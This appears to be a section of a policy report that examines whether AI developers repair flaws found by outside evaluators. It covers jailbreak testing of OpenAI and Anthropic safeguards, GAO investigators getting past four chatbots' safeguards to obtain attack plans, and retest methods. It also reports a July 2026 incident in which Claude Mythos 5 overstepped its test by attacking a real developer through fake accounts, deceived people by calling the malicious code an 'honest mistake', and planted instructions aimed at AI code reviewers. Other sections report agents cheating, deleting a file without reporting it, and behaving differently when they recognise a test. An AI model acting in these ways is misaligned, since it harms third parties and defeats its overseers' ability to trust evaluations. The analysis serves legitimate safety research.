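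This would probably count as a documented response under the Belfer Center's definition, because OpenAI names the evaluator, describes the flaws and says it fixed them. Someone applying the definition strictly might object that "fixed" is not a specific mitigation, but it is much more specific than a promise to strengthen security.

UK AISI's work on OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse was slower and more thorough. From May 2025, OpenAI gave the institute prototypes of unreleased safeguards, its internal rules on what counts as misuse, and models that would answer harmful requests. The institute could also read the written reasoning of the AI monitors that detect dangerous conversations. OpenAI switched off some protections so the institute could attack others separately, and it disabled the system that bans suspicious accounts.

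UK AISI sent OpenAI more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports. OpenAI says some led to engineering fixes, others to changes in how it enforces its policies, and others to more training for its classifiers, the models that flag dangerous content. For example, it says it used a set of universal jailbreaks that UK AISI had found to improve its monitoring and to measure the improvement. It says it also corrected product settings that had let harmful material through without moderation.

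OpenAI does not say how long it took to fix any single flaw, but its team and UK AISI's met about once a week until the release of GPT-5 in August. UK AISI would attack a prototype, OpenAI would strengthen it, and UK AISI would attack again. UK AISI had about three months for this, compared with the three days the Harrow Group had to check Larkfield's repair in the invented example from earlier.

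OpenAI reports that UK AISI considered the safeguards substantially stronger by the end. The institute could still find universal attacks, but they required sophisticated techniques and triggered many warnings. OpenAI argues that an ordinary user who triggered that many warnings would probably be banned. That is plausible but untested, because bans were turned off during the tests.

The two repairs that OpenAI describes would probably meet the Belfer Center's definition. The other reports are harder to classify because OpenAI groups them by type, so a reader can't match each report to a repair or tell whether every report led to one. The AI Security Institute's *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* confirms that OpenAI and Anthropic provided in-depth access, including non-public tools and details of their safeguards, but only the companies' own posts describe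 the flaws and fixes.

### Anthropic's classifiers

Anthropic published its account on the same day as OpenAI, 12 September 2025. The company had been working with the American institute for about a year. *Questions for the Record* (Clark, 2025), Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark's written answers to a congressional committee, dates their agreement to August 2024. NIST announced at the time that the institute planned to give both Anthropic and OpenAI feedback on possible safety improvements.

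Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes what that feedback led to. The two institutes attacked Constitutional Classifiers, Anthropic's system for detecting and blocking jailbreaks, on models including Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. Anthropic gave them early versions of the system, along with models ranging from unprotected to fully safeguarded. The institutes also had design documents, the detailed content rules, and a live view of the classifiers' scores, which showed how close each attempt came to succeeding.

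The testers found weaknesses both before and after Anthropic released the models. Anthropic gives five examples, and its responses to them vary a lot:

- It patched one group of flaws.
- A sophisticated universal jailbreak led it to restructure its safeguards, so that they would deal with the whole class of attack.
- Two other groups of attacks led to "improvements", one to its detection systems and the other to its filters.
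- When the post came out, it was still using a jailbreak from the testers' automated system to improve its safeguards.

The restructuring is the most impressive of these. Anthropic says it deliberately avoided the kind of narrow patch that Larkfield made. The restructuring and the patched flaws would very likely count as documented responses. The two sets of improvements are borderline, because Anthropic says little about what changed. The last example would not count, because the repair was unfinished. Anthropic was trying to show how well it responds to outsiders, and it documented between two and four responses to five findings.

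Anthropic does not say how long the repairs took. It kept giving the institutes access to its newest systems, which gave them a chance to check the repairs, but it does not report what happened when they tried the old attacks on the new safeguards, so readers have only its word that the redesign worked.

### Whether outside tests changed a release

In its post on external testing, OpenAI makes the more ambitious claim that third-party assessments have shaped its decisions about deploying models. None of its examples is a release that it delayed, restricted or cancelled because of an outsider's result, though that would be the most convincing evidence.

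For GPT-5, OpenAI lists the subjects that outside teams tested, such as scheming and hacking, and the access those teams had. It does not say that any result changed the release. OpenAI also invited specialists to try their own biology scenarios on ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5 and to score how much the models would help a novice. Those scores went into OpenAI's assessment before deployment, but the company does not say what difference they made.

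The clearest example concerns gpt-oss, a model whose weights OpenAI published. Weights are the numbers that determine how a model behaves, and anyone who downloads them can retrain the model. OpenAI therefore retrained gpt-oss as a malicious user might, to see whether it could reach the "High" danger threshold in biology or hacking. Because these experiments were expensive, OpenAI asked outsiders to review its methods and results rather than repeat the experiments.

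The review took several weeks. In response, OpenAI changed its final retraining procedure and published a list of the recommendations it had adopted, with reasons for rejecting the others. The outside reviewers clearly influenced the evidence behind the release decision, but it is much less clear whether they influenced the decision itself.

A reassuring result arguably shapes a decision too, because it gives OpenAI better grounds to go ahead with a release. But if the claim means only this, it would be true even if OpenAI had released every model exactly as planned.

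The gpt-oss review would not meet the Belfer Center's definition, because the reviewers criticised a test method and OpenAI improved that method without adding a mitigation to the model. Still, OpenAI documented its response better than developers did for most of the repairs above, showing which advice it rejected and why.

Contracts may make it hard to find cases where a company rejected an outsider's advice and released the model anyway. OpenAI's sample contract terms treat the assessor's work product, and the terms themselves, as confidential. Most of that protection lasts two years. Assessors who test a model before launch also need OpenAI's written approval to publish.

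Many evaluators want more freedom than this. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, asks companies to give evaluators who work inside them full editorial control. It also asks companies to let these evaluators disclose their methods, findings, access and terms, and to encourage them to report disagreements with company staff. OpenAI already meets one of the letter's conditions by never making payment depend on the result. But a right to approve publications, even if limited to confidentiality and accuracy, is hard to reconcile with full editorial control.

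### GAO's attack plans

On 18 November 2026, the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates for Congress, released the results of a test that the developers had not known about. The Belfer Center published its count the same day, but the GAO report falls outside its study period, which ended in August.

GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) covers the four AI platforms most used in April 2026: Claude, Grok, ChatGPT and Gemini. Investigators randomly assigned each platform to one of two scenarios, a bombing meant to cause mass casualties or an attack on the electrical grid. All four produced a feasible plan in under 12 hours. The platforms refused requests, removed information or suspended accounts, but GAO got past these safeguards with common techniques.

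GAO checked the plans through research, surveillance and interviews with experts, including the commander of a bomb squad. Within hours, the platforms assembled information that would otherwise have taken weeks or months to gather, though GAO notes on its summary page that the information wasn't new.

The investigators ran the test once on each platform, according to ABC News' *AI models used to plan 'viable' attack plots in test despite safeguards* (2026). One run is enough to show that someone can get a plan, but it provides little evidence of how often they would succeed or which platform is safest.

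FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test* (2026) reports that GAO discussed more than 300 prompts with one company. In its defence, the company's representatives said that a third of the prompts had produced harmless answers, a third had produced refusals, and the rest had produced attempts to steer the user towards something less harmful. Kevin Walsh, who speaks for GAO on the study, replied that the investigators had still got what they wanted.

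Walsh has the stronger argument, because a person planning an attack needs only one usable plan and can put up with 200 refusals on the way. The refusals would matter more if they led someone to intervene in time. Anthropic told GAO that it uses several layers of protection because it assumes any single one can fail. That is sensible, but in this test the layers did not stop any of the four platforms from producing a plan.

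GAO shared its findings with the companies when they asked. Anthropic objected to the comparison between models, and all four developers said they had improved their products since the test. They may well have, but about seven months passed between the test and publication. AI companies update their products constantly, so almost any product would have improved in that time, whether or not its developer had read GAO's findings.

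As FedScoop and ABC News describe them, these replies would not meet the Belfer Center's definition. They mention improvements in general terms but no specific change the company made because of GAO's test. Neither outlet reports a second round of testing to show whether the same approach still works.

GAO withheld the prompts and did not reveal which platform had produced which plan. This was reasonable, because publishing either could have helped an attacker. But it means outside researchers cannot repeat the test exactly, and no company has to answer publicly for a particular plan.

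### DeepSeek

CAISI has also published an evaluation of models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). Evaluators don't need DeepSeek's cooperation, because the company publishes its models' weights and anyone with suitable computers can run them.

Anthropic has run its own tests on DeepSeek's models. Clark reported that R1-0528, released in May 2025, refused only 4 of 24 expert-level questions about biological weapons that specialists had rated as concerning. Two Claude 4 models refused more of them, 13 and 12, but still failed to refuse about half.

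Clark was not neutral, since he represented a competitor and, in the same document, urged Congress to restrict DeepSeek's access to advanced chips. But he acknowledged that Anthropic's tests had found no capabilities that would create materially new national security risks.

Publishing a model's weights limits what its developer can do about a finding. OpenAI could repair ChatGPT Agent for everyone within a day because it runs on OpenAI's servers. DeepSeek could add a filter to its own service or train the next version to refuse more often, but neither would change the copies people had already downloaded. Users can also retrain a downloaded model to remove its safeguards.

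DeepSeek's response to CAISI's findings would be documented if the company published a specific change and credited CAISI with prompting it. DeepSeek has less reason than OpenAI to do this, and would probably be less likely to disclose a fix even if it made one after reading an American report. American companies can present cooperation with CAISI as a mark of responsibility, while a Chinese company would be crediting a foreign government that treats it as a rival. Clark wrote in September 2025 that DeepSeek, unlike the major American developers, had not published a policy requiring it to test for dangerous capabilities, so it also has no such commitment to meet.

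### Flaws reported by independent researchers

Researchers who have no agreement with a developer can test its model from an ordinary account, but this may break the developer's rules. *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (2025), a policy brief from Stanford's AI institute, HAI, reviewed the policies of seven leading developers and found that none offered comprehensive protection to outside researchers. Leading companies' terms of service prohibited much safety research, including jailbreaking a model to assess a national security threat, and researchers risked losing their accounts or facing legal action. According to the brief, companies often suspended researchers who reported flaws.

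The three companies whose coding tools Aonan Guan hijacked treated him better, since they paid him. But a payment does not count as a mitigation, and Anthropic's revised documentation would probably count only if it described a specific safeguard and credited Guan. Guan also had an advantage over many safety researchers because he had found a familiar kind of security flaw. The Stanford authors say some companies reward people for finding security flaws, but few strongly encourage broader safety research.

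One proposal is a safe harbour, a commitment from the developer not to punish researchers who test its systems in good faith. Researchers who look for flaws in ordinary software already have similar protection through voluntary company promises, established rules for disclosure and safeguards from the US Department of Justice. In March 2024, more than 350 researchers and advocates signed a letter asking for the same protection in AI. The argument for a safe harbour is that it would produce more evaluations, from a wider range of people who are more independent of the companies.

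Someone who wants to build a weapon could claim to be a researcher. A company that sees only the prompts may be unable to tell the difference, and GAO's investigators would have looked exactly like the attackers they were imitating. This is a good reason to attach conditions to a safe harbour, such as registering in advance, storing dangerous outputs securely and reporting flaws promptly. It is a much weaker reason to offer no safe harbour, because the terms of service may well deter a university's lawyers but are unlikely to deter a serious attacker.

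Even with legal protection, a researcher would still need to work out where to send a finding. GAO got past the safeguards of all four platforms with common techniques, so a flaw in one company's model may well exist in others. Currently, a researcher who finds such a flaw may have to identify and contact every affected company separately. A shared reporting channel could send the finding to all of them at once and record when each received it. If it also recorded their replies, it would provide much of the missing evidence about silent repairs.

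A channel like this would need strict controls, because a collection of working attacks on every major model would be very valuable to criminals. Small developers might also struggle to handle the volume of reports. The channel could start with only the most serious flaws and publish just the dates and outcomes until the companies had fixed the flaws.

The lack of protection also affects the Belfer Center's figures, because if a researcher drops a project for fear of losing an account, there is no report to count. A safe harbour could therefore lower the measured response rate at first by leading researchers to report more flaws.

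### Cooperation and repair

Cases in which the developer cooperated look much better than the others. OpenAI and Anthropic describe repairs in some detail, while the companies in GAO's test offered general assurances. Cooperation probably does lead to repairs to some extent.

Access made it easier to find the exact cause of a problem. Evaluators who could see a classifier's score or a monitor's reasoning could tell the company which part had failed. GAO's investigators could see only that a platform had eventually produced a plan. Regular meetings also let evaluators explain a flaw directly to the people who had to fix it.

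But the two groups also differ in the kind of flaw involved. CAISI gave OpenAI two distinct software vulnerabilities with a working demonstration. GAO showed that a persistent user can talk a general-purpose assistant into helping with an attack. Nobody knows how to eliminate this much broader weakness completely, so even with full cooperation, a company couldn't fix it within one business day.

The companies also chose which evaluators to work with and what to show them. A developer that already takes security seriously is more likely to invite a government institute to attack its products, and it would probably have fixed more flaws anyway. To isolate the effect of cooperation, researchers would need to compare how the same company handled similar flaws found by invited evaluators and by outsiders.

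The groups also differ in their sources, since developers wrote the detailed accounts of the cooperative cases and GAO wrote its own report. The notices from NIST and UK AISI support the companies' accounts in general terms but refer readers to the same two posts, so they add little independent evidence about specific repairs. An institute that relies on voluntary access may also hesitate to criticise the developer in public.

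Close cooperation can also fail in its own ways. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reports that models with internet access took 19 actions to try to hack third parties during safety testing by UK AISI.

The Belfer Center's sample may be missing most of the cooperative cases, because the study started from reports that evaluators had published, and in these cases the developers published the findings. Unless the institutes also published reports of the same flaws, the 25 successes would not include some of the best-documented repairs in the field. Any failures from the same private collaborations would also be missing from the 154 findings without a response.

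### Why published cases cannot give a repair rate

These cases show that outside findings can lead developers to fix flaws. They also suggest how this happens: the evaluator demonstrates a working attack, the developer's engineers learn exactly what failed, and someone tests the new version. The two flaws CAISI found seemed unimportant until the team showed that an attacker could use them, and OpenAI then fixed them within a day.

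The cases say almost nothing about how often this happens, because developers choose which ones to publish. Let s be the share of outside findings that lead to a repair. Suppose that developers publish a share p of the cases that ended in a repair, and a smaller share q of those that did not. The share of published cases with a repair is then

s × p / (s × p + (1 − s) × q).

The values in this table are invented. They assume that developers publish half of their successes and 1% of their failures.

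| Findings that really led to a repair (s) | Published cases that show a repair |
|---|---|
| 20% | 93% |
| 50% | 98% |
| 80% | 99.5% |

In these accounts, a company that fixed one flaw in five would look almost the same as one that fixed four in five. Reading more accounts would not help, because they would have been selected in the same way.

Outsiders also select which cases they report, often with the opposite bias. A researcher may be more likely to write about a finding that a company ignored than about one that led to a quick, polite fix. Combining the outsiders' cases with the developers' would therefore not produce an unbiased sample.

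A complete list from even one collaboration would be far more informative. OpenAI has said that UK AISI sent it more than a dozen vulnerability reports. It could publish a table listing, for each report, the date it arrived, the date of any repair and the result of UK AISI's retest. The table would not need to describe the attacks, and readers could use it to calculate a repair rate.

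## Repeat tests of whether a flaw was fixed

Such a table would still depend on OpenAI's willingness to publish it. An evaluator can avoid relying on the company by testing a model, publishing the result, waiting, and testing again. The second test will show that a flaw is gone even if the developer fixed it without telling anyone.

A retest can't show why a flaw disappeared, since the developer may have replaced the model for unrelated reasons. To estimate the effect of its first report, the evaluator also needs to retest companies that the report did not name.

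### The arithmetic

Suppose that in January an evaluator tests models from two of the invented developers from earlier, Larkfield and Pendry. It publishes Larkfield's result, keeps Pendry's private, and tests both again in July. The figures are the share of attempts in which a model gives dangerous help.

| Developer | January | July | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Larkfield (named) | 40% | 12% | −28 points |
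| Pendry (not named) | 36% | 26% | −10 points |

The estimated effect of naming Larkfield is its own change minus Pendry's:

(12 − 40) − (26 − 36) = −28 + 10 = −18 points.

Statisticians call this a difference in differences. Someone who looked only at Larkfield would credit the report with all 28 points of improvement, although Pendry improved by 10 points without any publicity.

The method assumes that Larkfield would also have improved by 10 points if the evaluator had published nothing, which may be false. If the evaluator named Larkfield because it had the worst score, part of that score was probably bad luck. Larkfield would then have done somewhat better in July anyway, and the estimate would be too high. If Pendry's engineers read the report on Larkfield and fixed the same flaw in their own model, the estimate would be too low.

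### The face-analysis audits

The best-known study of this kind tested an older type of software, which classifies a person's gender from a photograph. A 2018 audit, *Gender Shades*, had named IBM, Microsoft and Face++ as companies whose products made far more errors on darker-skinned women than on other groups. *Actionable Auditing* (Raji and Buolamwini, 2019) retested the three companies' products and added products from Amazon and Kairos, which the first audit had not covered.

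All three companies named in the first audit had released updates within seven months of it. Raji and Buolamwini found that the companies' error rates had fallen by 17.7 to 30.4 percentage points for darker-skinned women and by 5.72 to 8.3 points overall. They also found that Amazon's software misclassified 31.37% of darker-skinned women and Kairos's misclassified 22.50%.

Amazon and Kairos have no score from the first audit, so nobody can calculate how much they changed, and this comparison can't be treated as a difference in differences. They might have improved a lot from a very poor starting point.

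It is hard to believe that Amazon improved as much as the named companies. To match even the smallest improvement among them, Amazon would have had to start with an error rate of about 49%, close to the 50% expected from guessing between two genders at random. To match the largest, it would have had to start at about 62%, which is worse than guessing. Kairos could have matched the smallest improvement by starting at about 40%, which is bad but possible. The missing scores therefore leave more doubt about Kairos than about Amazon.

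Even with those scores, five companies would be a small sample, and the auditors hadn't chosen at random which ones to name. The named companies may have had more engineers working on the problem, or updates already on the way. Both audits also used the same set of photographs, the Pilot Parliaments Benchmark, so a company could have tuned its software to do well on similar pictures. Still, there is decent evidence that naming companies helped, because all three named companies made most or all of the improvement one would hope for after a public audit, while the other two had large errors of the same type.

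### Repeated tests of frontier models

There is no example this clear for frontier models. For safeguards, the closest equivalent is UK AISI's measurement of how much work it takes to defeat them. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) compares how long the institute's experts needed to find a universal jailbreak in successive generations of models. The time rose from minutes to several hours, roughly a 40-fold increase.

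Working time is a better measure here than success or failure. The experts broke the safeguards both times, so a pass-or-fail test would have shown no progress, but an attack that takes a specialist several hours will deter many more people than one that takes minutes. Working time also depends on who is attacking, so if the experts became more skilled between tests, the safeguards improved by more than the figures suggest. Without a comparison group, it is unclear how much of the improvement came from outside testing, though the weekly exchanges between UK AISI and OpenAI make some influence likely.

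A newer source, the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, could eventually cover many more companies. The security firm Gray Swan launched it in December 2026. It has 17 sets of tests and covers 78 models. Gray Swan runs the tests on new releases and publishes every result, but keeps the test items private so that developers don't train on them.

*OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes one set of tests that measures how often AI agents cheat. It uses 25 scenarios in 11 environments and repeats each variant five times. In one scenario, an agent that was supposed to free up space in a shared store deleted a file another team was still using and didn't report it. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated in 62.8%.

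Gemini 4 Neon's improved result on this tracker, cheating in 8.0% of runs, doesn't mean Google fixed whatever was wrong with Gemini 3.8 Flash, because they are different products. Gemini 4 Hydrogen, from the same generation as Neon, cheated in 18.6%. When two models from the same generation differ by more than ten points, a ten-point fall from one version to the next is weak evidence of a deliberate fix.

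Gray Swan publishes everything, so the tracker also has no unnamed companies to compare with named ones. A researcher could instead check whether models improve more on the hazards Gray Swan has publicised than on similar hazards it hasn't measured. That comparison will need at least another generation of models.

### The July 2026 incident

The most detailed retest of a frontier model followed an accident. In July 2026, UK AISI was testing how well several models could break into a simulated computer network and retrieve a protected piece of data. It ran the test 122 times. According to UK AISI's *Incident Report*, its security team noticed unusual data transfers on 28 July and found that in 10 of the runs, an agent had acted against real people and organisations on the live internet.

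UK AISI catalogued 19 unsanctioned actions, 17 by Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. It had given the models internet access and switched off the developers' safeguards against hacking to see everything the models could do. It later acknowledged that, to some degree, "our evaluation design choices and specific configurations enabled the behaviour", according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Identities* (2026).

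XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) gives the fullest account of the worst run. After trying permitted methods and failing, Mythos 5 concluded that the target network probably got software from GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and searched for a project to attack. It chose one that belonged to a real developer with no connection to the test.

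Mythos 5 bypassed GitHub's sign-up checks to open an account, submitted a change containing malicious code, and emailed the developer to urge approval. This was an attempted supply-chain attack, which reaches a target through software the target relies on. When an outside programmer warned that the code was malicious, Mythos 5 used a fake account to vouch for the code. It called the problem an "honest mistake", appeared to correct it, then tried to put the malicious code back. The developer never accepted the change, and the attack ended only when the run reached its token limit. UK AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

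In its October assessment, Anthropic called this conduct "a severe form of dishonesty". Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports unsanctioned actions in nine of 43 Mythos 5 runs. The episode I have just described was the worst of the nine. XenoSpectrum reports that in six of the other eight runs, Mythos 5 repeatedly guessed at the evaluation computer's password, and in five it tried to plant instructions for AI tools that might review its code.

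### The replay

UK AISI then tried to find out why Mythos 5 had done this and whether other models would do the same. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) describes two experiments. In both, another AI model simulated the internet, so no attack could reach anyone.

In the first experiment, the researchers restarted the original run just before the malicious submission. On long tasks, a model works from a summary of what it has done so far. The researchers added to that summary up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the developer was a real person outside the test. Mythos 5 kept attacking in every run, even with all 16 additions. When the researchers added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it still attacked in 3 of 25 runs.

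When asked directly after about four edits, Mythos 5 usually said that an attack would harm a real person and was out of bounds, but it attacked anyway when the researchers let it continue the task. Researchers who retested models only by asking what they would do could therefore have missed the problem.

In the second experiment, Järviniemi and colleagues tested eight models in 100 new scenarios where a similar attack was possible. They counted how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the test.

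| Model | Developer | Runs with an attempted attack |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | Anthropic | 60% |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | 32% |
| Opus 4.8 | Anthropic | 8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 7% |
| Opus 5 | Anthropic | 1% |
| Mythos 5.1 | Anthropic | 0.3% |
| Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | 0% |

Mythos 5.1, the successor to Mythos 5, attacked in about one run out of 300. Someone who ran only the 100 scenarios would have concluded that Anthropic had almost eliminated the problem. But in the first experiment, Mythos 5.1 was one of the models that frequently continued the original attack, even when it said that doing so would harm a real person. It may be much less likely to start an attack than to continue one already under way.

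GPT-5.5's score of zero also needs careful interpretation, because when the model held back, its written reasoning mostly cited practical obstacles, such as being unable to carry out the attack, rather than the harm. A more capable model that reasoned the same way might have attacked. OpenAI's next two models did attack more often, and UK AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) had already reported the increase in September.

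### Why evaluation awareness weakens a retest

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to tell that it is being tested. The face-analysis programs had no such ability. If a frontier model picks up signs that its developer or a safety institute is testing it, it may refuse to attack but behave differently when a customer uses it.

In only 2% of runs, Mythos 5 wrote that it might be in a test of its conduct. The newer Anthropic models raised this possibility much more often, so Järviniemi and colleagues could not say with confidence whether those models had better intentions or were better at spotting the test. According to XenoSpectrum, Anthropic suggested that improved training may have contributed.

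To see how much test awareness would have to explain, suppose that Mythos 5.1 never attacks when it recognises a test, and that the runs it recognises as tests are otherwise like the rest. If a is the share of runs it recognises, its attack rate in the others is 0.33% / (1 − a).

| Runs recognised as a test (a) | Attack rate in the other runs |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0.3% |
| 50% | 0.7% |
| 90% | 3.3% |
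| 99% | 33% |

Test awareness could explain the whole fall from 60% only if Mythos 5.1 recognised about 99.4% of the runs as tests. If it recognised 90%, it had still improved a great deal. These figures are uncertain because they rest on one attack in 300 runs. The true rate could plausibly be nearly 2%, which would raise the 3.3% in the table to about 18%. Even then, Mythos 5.1 would have to have recognised nearly all the runs for there to have been no real improvement in these scenarios.

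A model can suspect that it is being tested without writing that down, so counting its written suspicions gives only a minimum. Transformer's *Claude Mythos knows when it's breaking the rules* reports that Anthropic used tools that examine a model's internal workings and found unwritten suspicion in about 29% of test transcripts from an earlier model, Mythos Preview.

*Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that similar tools found awareness shaping an actual choice in 35% of Mythos 5.1's audit transcripts and 43% of those from the later Mythos 5.2. These shares are far below 99%, but they come from Anthropic's own audits, and the rate in UK AISI's scenarios could be very different. As cheema points out, Anthropic has said little about how much this awareness changes what the model does.

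A model may also decide that its surroundings are fake, which could bias a retest in the opposite direction. GPT-6 Astra stated in 89% of runs that its tool results were fabricated. If it attacked because it thought nobody could get hurt, its 32% attack rate may overstate how often it would attack on the real internet.

That isn't a good reason to dismiss the result, because models are sometimes wrong about whether a situation is real. In the July test, Mythos 5 described a real developer as a "persona". In four other incidents that Anthropic investigated, the evaluators had told Claude it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected it to the real internet.

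Even if Mythos 5.1's improvement is real, UK AISI's finding may not have caused it. Anthropic had released the new model by 9 September, about five weeks after the August incident report. In July it had already disclosed similar incidents in its own testing, so it had other reasons to work on the problem. The OpenAI models can't serve as a comparison group that the report didn't name, because it also named GPT-5.6 Sol.

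### What a good retest would need

A good retest needs an initial measurement of every company, including those the evaluator doesn't name. Because hiding a dangerous flaw from its developer for an experiment would be hard to defend, the evaluator could tell every developer privately at once, then publish the companies' results in random order over several months. Companies still waiting for publication would be the comparison group. This would measure only what publicity adds to a private warning.

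The second test should combine the old items with new ones that test for the same weakness. Larkfield's filter, for instance, worked much better on Harrow's old requests than on the new ones. The evaluator should also run the old and new models side by side with the same budget and settings, as UK AISI did with Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.1. It should test them with the safeguards both on and off, since a developer may have fixed the product customers use without changing the underlying model.

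To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 10% to 5% in how often a flaw appears, an evaluator needs about 430 independent runs of each version. Five runs of the same scenario are not fully independent, so the evaluator would usually need more.

Retests also depend on access, and a developer that can decline them can decline those it expects to fail. Jones (2026) reports in *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* that Anthropic released the model without submitting it to UK AISI, the first time it had bypassed the institute. UK AISI later tested it with the hacking safeguards off and the model's full reasoning visible, which an ordinary customer could not have arranged.

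Evaluation awareness is the hardest problem to solve. The July test was good evidence about Mythos 5 because it involved an attack on a real developer, which is also why nobody should repeat it. UK AISI no longer gives models internet access by default in its hacking tests. Its retests have to use simulations, which a capable model may recognise as tests.

An evaluator can at least measure how much recognising a test affects a model's behaviour by building each scenario in several versions, some obviously artificial and some copied closely from real work. Suppose a model recognises 80% of the artificial versions as tests and 20% of the realistic ones. If it attacks in 2% of both, the improvement is probably genuine. If it attacks in 2% of the artificial versions and 30% of the realistic ones, the developer has mostly produced a model that behaves well when it recognises a test.

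## What developers' own documents show about outside testing

Few researchers could carry out retests like these, but anyone can read what developers publish. If outside findings influence a company's decisions, there should be some evidence of this in its system cards, safety framework or reports to investors. Several teams have counted what such documents contain, but mostly to answer other questions, so their figures are only indirect evidence of how companies respond to outside findings.

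### Outside tests in system cards

*Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* classed 68% of evaluations as internal. The other 32% come to about 166, or an average of 2.2 per system card, compared with 4.7 internal ones. System cards do mention outside tests, but the average doesn't show how many cards mention none. The same outside evaluators appear in different developers' cards, which is unsurprising because, according to *Frontier AI Auditing*, the field has only a small number of specialised private evaluators and a few government agencies.

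Developers choose which evaluation results to feature in their system cards, and those results need not reflect badly on them. *The AI Eval Political Economy* argues that developers have used somewhat scary results about their models' capabilities to their own advantage. This is plausible, because a model that does worryingly well on a hacking test also looks impressive to customers who want one that programs well. A developer has much less to gain from reporting that an outsider defeated its safeguards.

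The label "third-party" can also cover work that relies heavily on the developer. METR (2026) describes contributing to the system card for Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.1 under an unpaid agreement. METR drafted a summary, Anthropic could review and edit it, and METR approved the final text. The assessment drew mainly on background information and on what Anthropic supplied, including scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with a staff member. METR also ran a few tests of its own over ten business days. Someone counting outside evaluations would probably give this one the same weight as a three-month attack on a company's safeguards.

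Averages per system card exclude models released without one. The research firm SemiAnalysis instead reviewed 857 models that nine leading Chinese companies released between 2021 and 15 September 2026, according to China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026), which relays a Reuters report. SemiAnalysis found published safety results that it could match to a specific model for 31 of them (3.6%), and nine of those had such results at or before launch. It found no safety disclosure for 813 models. The remaining 13 presumably had some disclosure that SemiAnalysis couldn't match to a particular model.

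If the 31 include results from the companies' own tests, outside findings appeared for even fewer releases. But the 3.6% can't be fairly compared with the figures for system cards, because the nine companies averaged about 95 releases each, and few of those can have been frontier models. A fair comparison would need a list of every American release too, including the minor ones.

Much outside testing happens after release, too late to be included in a system card. In *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*, Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) compared 186 reports that developers issued at release with 248 later sources, 211 of them entirely from third parties. They scored how well each covered seven subjects: bias, sensitive content, unequal performance between groups, environmental costs, privacy, financial costs, and the working conditions of people who prepare data and moderate content.

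Developers' reports were sparse and often superficial, and their coverage of bias and environmental impact was declining. Outside evaluations covered bias, harmful content and unequal performance more broadly and rigorously. The selection rules may explain some of the difference in rigour, because the researchers required peer review for outside papers but not for developers' blog posts and press releases.

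The sample has little overlap with the Belfer Center's. Reuel, who co-leads the lab behind the Belfer Center's count with Casper, left out reports by UK AISI, METR and Apollo because they deal with other dangers, such as biological weapons. The interviews are more relevant. They suggest that developers give low priority to disclosing facts that only they can report with authority, such as where the training data came from, unless disclosure helps to sell the product or satisfies a rule. Only the developer can publish a documented response to an outside finding, too. If the same priorities apply, most findings will go unanswered until a customer or a regulator asks about them.

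### What safety frameworks promise

A developer's safety framework should say in advance what the developer will do if an outsider finds a serious problem. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored 12 frameworks against 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%. The median was 18%.

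Those percentages measure companies against a demanding ideal, taken from an earlier paper led by Siméon Campos of SaferAI, who also co-authored the scoring. A company could reasonably object that SaferAI had marked it down for not following SaferAI's own plan. But Stelling and colleagues also calculated that a company matching the best of the 12 on every criterion would score 54%, three times the median. Much of the shortfall therefore comes from omitting things that a competitor has already promised to do.

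The wording of the frameworks matters more for outside findings than the scores do. Stelling and colleagues found that most developers use phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for major steps, including pausing development, and that it is unclear who has the final say or a veto. Even when a company's own condition for halting a release is met, the company can therefore be committed only to considering a halt.

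The promises about outside testing are similarly loose. According to *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026), many developers say in their frameworks that they use third-party evaluations where appropriate. Suppose the framework of Larkfield, the invented developer from earlier, promises this and also promises to consider a pause. Larkfield could decide that no outside test was appropriate, or it could commission one, receive an alarming result, consider a pause and decide against it. Either way, it would have kept its promises. California can fine a large developer up to $1 million for violating its own framework, but Stelling and colleagues note that what counts as a violation is legally unclear.

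A company also needs someone whose job is to pursue what outside evaluators find. Seven of the 12 frameworks scored zero for involving internal auditors, and the median score for having a dedicated executive risk officer was also zero. Some companies had weakened their commitments in later versions without clear justification, so an evaluator that relied on a promise in one version might find it missing from the next.

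These scores apply to documents, and a company may behave better or worse than its framework requires. Direct evidence about release decisions is scarcer. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* starts from the premise that evaluations before release increasingly shape those decisions, but its main figures cover who did the evaluations and who paid for them. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that outside evaluators' work inside a company may achieve little if the findings have little influence on its decisions.

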